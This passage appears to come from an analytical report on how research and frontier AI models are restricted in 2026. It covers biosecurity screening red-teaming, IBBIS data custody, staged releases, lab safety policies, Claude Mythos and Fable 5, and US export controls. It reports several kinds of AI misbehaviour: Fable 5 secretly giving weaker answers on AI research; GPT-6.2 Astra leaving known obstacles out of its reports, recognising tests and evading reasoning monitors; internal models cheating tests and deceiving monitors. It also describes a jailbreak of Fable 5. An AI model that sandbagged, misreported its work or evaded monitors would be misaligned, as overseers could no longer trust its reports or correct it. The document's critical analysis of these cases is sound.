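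It had little chance to do so in the first months. On 28 July NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, said that projects the agency had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the review body and detailed guidance existed. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the guidance for universities. The policy also gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. As of early October, the government had apparently announced neither the review body nor the guidance, so the flagged projects could not continue or be reviewed.

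The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review of potentially dangerous papers but doesn't require it. The government instead considers the risk of publication when it decides whether to fund the work. Reviewers of the proposed work must consider information hazards among the possible harms to society, and an agency can attach conditions on communication to a grant. Researchers then know the terms before they start, unlike Fouchier and Kawaoka.

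Private research is mostly outside the rules. Universities that take federal money must report potentially dangerous work that others fund, but the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. The government says a complete ban would need a new statute. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. So a company that designs proteins on its own computers, with its own money, can still decide what to publish.

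### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Microsoft had faced such a decision two years earlier. Researchers can order DNA by sending a company the sequence as text. Many companies first use software to check the order for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. AI tools for designing proteins can suggest a version of a protein that has a different sequence but may still do the same job. The software might not recognise that version.

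In late 2023 a Microsoft team began to test this while preparing a case study for a workshop. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team used AI tools to generate thousands of altered versions of known dangerous proteins, including the poison ricin. They converted these into DNA sequences and ran them through screening software. They also used computer models to estimate which versions would probably still work. The study was done entirely on computers, so it measured whether the software would notice an order and did not show that the altered proteins were toxic.

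*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026), a review of such tests, reports that in every case some altered versions got past at least one screening system before the repair. After the repair, the systems flagged 97% of the versions most likely to keep their function. The detection rate across all altered versions was lower, but missing a protein that no longer works does little harm.

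The remaining 3% could still matter. If each order independently had a 3% chance of passing, someone who placed 25 different orders would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, a customer whose orders keep setting off alarms should attract attention after the first few, but that depends on the companies investigating the alarms and telling each other about them, as well as on the software.

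Unlike the flu researchers, the team knew who could fix the weakness. Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, says that Microsoft approached an industry group of more than 40 DNA companies, and that the participants followed a standard procedure for disclosing software flaws. The makers of four screening tools joined the work. Microsoft's chief scientific officer says in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that the partners spent ten months secretly testing the systems and developing fixes, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use.

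The wait seems justified, because publishing sooner would have revealed the weakness while most companies still had it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools in the age of AI-assisted protein design* (2026), by the same group, gives some evidence that the improvement held. The group tested four repaired tools on altered sequences split into short pieces. Two detected the pieces reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the others.

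A repaired tool helps only if companies use it well. In May 2024 three researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised pieces of DNA related to the 1918 flu virus. The industry group called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from respected laboratories linked to MIT. It also said that its members had screened the orders correctly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the test and this reply. The reply does not remove the concern, because a trusted customer can still be an impostor or make a mistake.

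From 13 October 2026, a US government standard for DNA screening was due to require companies to look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that guidance on how to do this had still not appeared by 2 October.

### IBBIS as keeper of the data

After the repair, the team still had to decide what to do with its data and code, which could help someone look for further gaps. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted to limit the risk of misuse.

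The team published the paper but gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS keeps the material in tiers by how dangerous it is, with summaries in the lowest, sensitive technical data above them, and the most critical software at the top. Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

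Campbell had objected that redaction left practical questions unanswered. The arrangement with IBBIS answers most of them.

| Question | H5N1 papers, 2012 | Toxin paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the withheld material? | The authors, with no agreed custodian | IBBIS |
| Who may see it? | People with a legitimate need, whom nobody had defined | Researchers who give their identity, affiliation and a relevant purpose |
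| Who decides? | Nobody had the job | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| What keeps it confidential? | No workable system | Signed agreements with non-disclosure terms |

The arrangement relies on contracts, so the parties did not have to wait for a new law. It also had advantages that the flu case lacked: the companies that needed the details most had them before publication, the authors wanted the restrictions, and they had two years to work them out.

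Once an approved user has a copy of the data, IBBIS depends on that person's honesty and security. A leak can't be reversed, even if the user is punished for breaking a signed agreement. The tiers reduce this risk by giving each user only what the project requires. The agreement with IBBIS allows it to release material when the danger has passed, and names other trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS closes. Few of the nuclear and intelligence secrets described earlier came with such plans.

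### Who oversees IBBIS

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, launched IBBIS in February 2024 and described it as independent (NTI (2024)). IBBIS is a Swiss foundation (StiftungSchweiz, *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation*). Swiss foundations answer to a public authority that checks whether they spend their money on their stated purpose. This oversight protects against theft or a change of mission, but the authority does not judge whether a particular biologist should see certain toxin data.

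IBBIS also has ties to the study. One of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is listed as a contributor to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the access programme permanently. Both ties have good reasons behind them, since a custodian needs to understand the material and a permanent endowment leaves it less dependent on future donations than annual grants would. But a scientist who wanted the data to challenge the paper would have to ask an organisation that helped to write it.

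Nothing suggests that IBBIS has misused this position. But Microsoft's account describes no appeal for applicants whom the committee rejects and no outside review of its choices. As a foundation, IBBIS has to explain its finances to a public authority, but it has to explain its access decisions to hardly anyone. It could publish the number of requests it receives and refuses, with general reasons for the refusals, and let experts who had no part in the study hear appeals. Neither step would reveal dangerous data.

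### The warning about mirror bacteria

The flu researchers and the toxin team already had their results when they considered what to withhold. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* tried to stop research before it produced mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and few natural predators could consume them, so they might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had worked towards making mirror cells.

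The scientists published a long technical report with the warning and asked funders not to support work aimed at creating the organisms. Such a warning creates an attention hazard because it tells hostile groups about a possible weapon. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would take a large effort by skilled laboratories. A small hostile group could do little with the warning, while the laboratories and funders able to do the work could decide against it before they had spent much money or many people had built careers on it. Publicizing the screening weakness that Microsoft found would have been far riskier, because the AI tools needed to exploit it already existed.

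The warning affected policy within two years. A footnote in the U.S. Government's 2026 policy classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Laboratories funded privately or by other governments can still try to create them, and the warning's effect there depends on whether scientists and funders choose to heed it.

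## How AI companies decide who may use a dangerous model

NSDD-189 does not cover research that AI companies pay for themselves, so each company decides whether to offer a model to everyone, only to approved users, or to no one outside the company. Several companies now have written policies for this decision, but none of those policies existed in 2019, when such a case first attracted wide attention.

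### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it had learned to do from 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would not release the trained model because it feared malicious uses. It instead published a much smaller version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) compared with 1,558 million in the full model.

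OpenAI released a larger version in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the initial decision was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. It also reported that OpenAI had adopted the idea of a staged release only in May, three months after it withheld the model.

The stages gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse while outside partners studied the model. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plan to publish the full one, but neither did. In November it reported that people found GPT-2's writing convincing. Readers in a Cornell University survey had rated the credibility of texts from each version, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version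 half its size. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

We can't tell from the lack of misuse whether the caution was necessary. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to criminals. By November other groups had released larger models, so withholding the last version now offered little protection against misuse. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case.

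OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back after publishing it. The company now keeps its strongest models on its own computers and lets customers send them requests, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. This lets both companies give different users access to different capabilities.

### Thresholds and who signs off

OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, High and Critical. When OpenAI updated the policy in April 2025, it explained that a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal (Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)).

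Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each model against these definitions. Before release, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's top executives can approve or reject the recommendation without the consent of anyone outside the company, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

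The executives can also change the rules. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce any such change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but in late October it was still applying the April 2025 version.

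Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

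Anthropic has replaced its public promise to pause with a report, published every three to six months, that explains the risks from its models and its reasons for proceeding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but decided that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, but a public promise at least made going ahead harder. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

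Anthropic's executives need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that other companies already create. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it can also request an outside review of a report, according to Anthropic. Williams and Freund wanted to require board approval for every release above a certain level of capability, which the February policy did not do.

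The thresholds in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. They do not cover hacking, and the February rewrite had removed the policy's earlier references to it. So when Anthropic withheld a model that April because of its hacking ability, none of these thresholds required it to.

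### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

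Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. This comparison is more informative than the total number of flaws the model found, because finding a flaw is much easier than exploiting it.

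Outsiders could check some of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the OpenBSD repair in the public record and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted Linux and curl maintainers who said that AI-written reports of flaws had recently gone from mostly worthless to good. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes that can later prove it knew about them in April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are, so at the time outsiders mostly had to trust Anthropic's claim of "thousands".

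Anthropic chose eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It chose them because attackers could reach a very large share of the world's computers through their systems. It also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners would use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals had anything similar, and Anthropic promised a public report on the results within 90 days.

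Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. The free use helps people find flaws, but volunteers and a few paid maintainers have to repair many of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was already spending hours a day on reports of flaws, most of them good. Giving maintainers a larger share of the money might have protected users sooner.

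The head start was also short. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June, less than three months later, an unnamed source said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). If that description is right, the partners had less time than Graham expected.

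Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, as it records in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This roughly quadrupled the number of participants. A larger group can repair more software, but each new member also creates another opportunity for an intruder or a dishonest employee to misuse the model.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class. It sold one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

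The safeguards sort requests using a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise risky subjects. If a request concerns hacking or certain topics in biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also diverts attempts at distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Distillation could give other people a model without safeguards, and competitors can also use it to copy a product, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to prevent it.

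A classifier that catches nearly every dangerous request will also stop many harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and divert about 10,000 harmless ones. Penn said Anthropic had been "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected these mistakes to become rarer. The mistakes also complicated independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of the tests when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

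By November Anthropic had two access programmes for people whose legitimate work sets off the classifiers, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Since October the security programme has had three levels of access, and members of Project Glasswing move to the level called Specialized Access. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted access for security researchers, government partners and companies it has vetted.

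| Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Project Glasswing partners and other chosen organisations | $25 / $125, after free credits |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | The public, with safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Organisations accepted through either programme | $8 / $40 |

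The price fell by about two-thirds in seven months, so an organisation's access now depends less on money than on whether Anthropic accepts it. For ordinary scientific work, rejection may make little difference. On a benchmark of research tasks done with code, Anthropic reports 74.6% for the public version of its November model and 75.3% for the restricted one. Rejection affects a security team much more, because its work involves hacking, which the safeguards are meant to stop.

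Soon after the June launch, Anthropic temporarily withdrew both versions because of a US Commerce Department directive. The department was able to overrule the company's choice of customers.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Under another restriction, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers when it detected requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, and did not tell the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

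Readers found the paragraph within hours, and those who protested included people who usually support Anthropic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limits but said it would make them visible. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Anthropic would alert users it suspected of trying to build a highly capable AI.

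Anthropic had therefore made two decisions and apologized for only one. The reason for restricting the help is that AI research could speed up the development of models more dangerous than Fable 5. Anthropic argued that its safeguards avoided helping those most willing to break its terms of use. Making the limits visible does not address the objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, that Anthropic went on using its best model for the same research. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

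Secretly weakening an answer may lead some users to give up, whereas users who see a refusal can reword the request until it gets through. But honest users can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. They may pay for it, build on it and publish a wrong result, and they can't report a false alarm they don't know about. The damage also goes well beyond 0.03% of requests, since anyone doing AI research has reason to doubt every answer. Anthropic published the policy, so it was never entirely secret, but researchers still can't tell which answers are weakened. A visible refusal would have withheld the same help without misleading anyone.

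### OpenAI's Astra models

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical definition for hacking, the first time a model had reached the company's highest threshold. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was restricting particular uses of a model that most customers could buy.

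In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to all subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. It charges developers $1 for each million tokens the model reads, and suggests using the model for tasks such as copying details from invoices into accounting software. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Once executives decide that the safeguards are sufficient, the threshold doesn't limit how many people may use the model. Safety then depends on whether the safeguards work, and a cheap, widely available model gives far more people a chance to test them.

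In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons unrelated to the threshold. The model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

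OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but thinks the company's protections would fail when they mattered most.

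The omitted obstacles resemble one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The successor may have been much better in this respect than GPT-6.1 Astra but still worse than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would need to see the cancelled model's results, and the standard it failed, to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or decided to tolerate more of it.

### Models that stay inside the company

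A company can also keep a model for itself. In August Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2, which did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Employees were using it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, to write code, generate data and carry out longer tasks. Anthropic had no plans to offer it to customers, and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

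On 24 November Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal, or even stop training new ones. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries. The first is that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and advanced models learn to cheat on the tests and get around restrictions. The second is that the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees think these problems can be solved, while others want training to stop. Some also fear that executives will put profit before safety.

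Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It said it might slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model in order to strengthen security (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*). OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The reply is right about some dangers, since a model that nobody outside the company can use doesn't help an outside criminal unless he steals it. But employees give internal models access to the company's code and computers. Axios linked unreleased models to major safety incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Anthropic's policy warns that sabotage is most likely, in the near term, to come from systems used widely inside AI companies, which could influence how their successors are trained and tested.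 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before the Axios report, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

If a model is unsafe even for internal use, the remedy is to restrict its internal use or stop training it, as some of the employees wanted. The reply does not justify releasing such a model, because release would add misuse by outsiders to the dangers that already exist inside the company.

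Keeping models internal also increases the advantage that Howard complained about. Axios reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Researchers elsewhere cannot use that version. They may not know such a model exists, because Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover an internal model only when the company judges that the model adds significant risk beyond its public ones. One compromise under discussion would give outsiders access through scientific, mathematical and business applications that expose only part of what a model can do.

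### Objections to private selection

Private companies now choose who gets an early chance to defend against AI-assisted hacking. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners of Project Glasswing. *Release tension* (2026) reports that within days, the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too. Anthropic could defend its choices by pointing to how many people use the partners' software. That is a good reason to include Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for choosing one bank over another.

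Anthropic has not claimed that it should keep this role. It wrote in April that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be best placed to do such work "in the medium term", and it says in its scaling policy that third parties should judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. Its October programme lets security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation, which is fairer than a private list, but Anthropic still judges the applicants. By contrast, the biologists' data went to IBBIS, a custodian separate from Microsoft, though the two had close ties.

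The restrictions also favour companies that are already large. Amazon, Google and Microsoft got early access to the model and sell access to it through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller competitors. Anthropic responds that it promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, gave money to open-source groups and let maintainers of open-source software apply. These measures help small projects more than they help a new security company that competes with the partners.

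Most countries had no organisation in the project even after it expanded. Repairing a flaw in Linux or Windows protects users everywhere, including in countries that Anthropic never invited, but it does not help a tax agency or hospital fix flaws in its own software. When Anthropic launched the project, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The exclusion of some countries therefore probably follows from the company's strategy, and adding more partners would not end it.

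In 2019, critics accused OpenAI of using caution to serve its commercial interests. Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its power, and an exclusive customer list makes others want to join it. Much more money is now at stake, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, though OpenAI later postponed its sale until 2027. Willison accepts that claims of danger build excitement but thinks the caution over Mythos Preview was justified, because independent maintainers had already seen what such models could do. OpenAI can cite GPT-6.1 Astra, which it gave up while competing with Anthropic, as evidence against the charge.

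A company can have both motives at once. The commercial motive better explains how soon a restriction ends than why it began. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it filed confidentially for its share sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The safeguards may have been ready on those dates, but only the companies' own employees and board members had to agree that they were.

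## Government review of AI models under unpublished rules

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government forced it off the market. Over the following months, the Trump administration became more involved in deciding when and to whom AI companies release their strongest models. It worked mostly through confidential letters and voluntary agreements, and it kept its main set of rules secret.

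### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version, unless the company obtained a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

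The letter did not explain the danger. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave older and weaker models the same tasks, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

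Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could not compare the result with the government's evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received that evidence only verbally.

The order also poorly matched the danger officials described. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not apply to American criminals. Mythos 5's users were vetted organisations that already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to cut them off.

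Some observers suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising the danger of its own product. Officials could claim to be acting on the warnings it gave about Mythos Preview in April.

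### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Bloomberg published this one four days later. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

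Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the department had the authority to impose the restrictions. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to people from every foreign country. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if the models qualify, the department can restrict only their export.

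Under the department's rules, a company that "releases" technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as having exported it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that a foreign company with enough of the model's answers can copy the model by distillation. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can, with much work, reconstruct the programmer's source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By this reasoning, the order was easiest to justify for foreign employees who handle the weights and hardest to justify for ordinary customers.

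Lawfare viewed the legal framework more favorably, calling it "at least a facially plausible" one. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives questioned the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a company sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. As in the *Progressive* case, this left the legal question unresolved.

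### What ended the controls

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Reddie reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the department imposed them, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company committed to looking for security risks and dealing with them, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity.

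In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". As Spencer Fane notes, the letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also undisclosed, so Anthropic's customers cannot tell what would make them lose access to the model again.

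A defender of the government could say that it got a stronger safeguard and closer cooperation in under three weeks, whereas a new law might have taken years. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which was not in place when the company got its models back.

### The executive order on voluntary review

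Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the executive order that led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It also set up a voluntary review of new models and said that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the following arrangement:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability.
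2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. It may work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* says that draft was mandatory, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the May draft was voluntary and ruled out licensing too.

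Giving this role to the NSA revives the agency's old conflict between spying and defence, since the government could have a month with a model that finds software flaws before the people who repair such flaws get access to it. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models, but does not say what the limits are or whether officials must report flaws they find while testing.

The government was involved in releases before officials had finished the framework. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, at the government's request. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. After what had happened to Anthropic, companies had good reason to volunteer, and Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice".

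### What is known about the framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and described it at a meeting with invited companies three days later. They told the companies that it would not be published. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most smaller and open-source developers did not attend.

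Public knowledge of the terms comes partly from the executive order and partly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) compiles the leaked terms from a person familiar with the briefing and from other news reports.

| Question | Confirmed by the executive order | Reported from leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
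| When does the review happen? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, when the model is almost ready to launch |
| Who is in charge? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration run the review |
| How is the model protected? | Unspecified limits on security, confidentiality and use | A secure environment with detailed access logs, and limits on use by the company's own staff |
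| Are open-weight models included? | The order does not mention them | Apparently not |

If the limit on staff is real, it would add significantly to the order, which does not cover how companies use their own unreleased models. But the limit would last only as long as the review, so a company could still use a model internally for months before submitting it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Exempting these models from review would leave out the releases for which a prior check is most valuable, because the developer can never take them back. It would also leave out the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although Chinese companies would probably not volunteer for an American review.

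### The dispute over publication

The Next Web offers a security argument for keeping the review criteria confidential, an argument the administration had not made publicly. If the government published them, sophisticated adversaries would learn what it checks and what it misses. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it.

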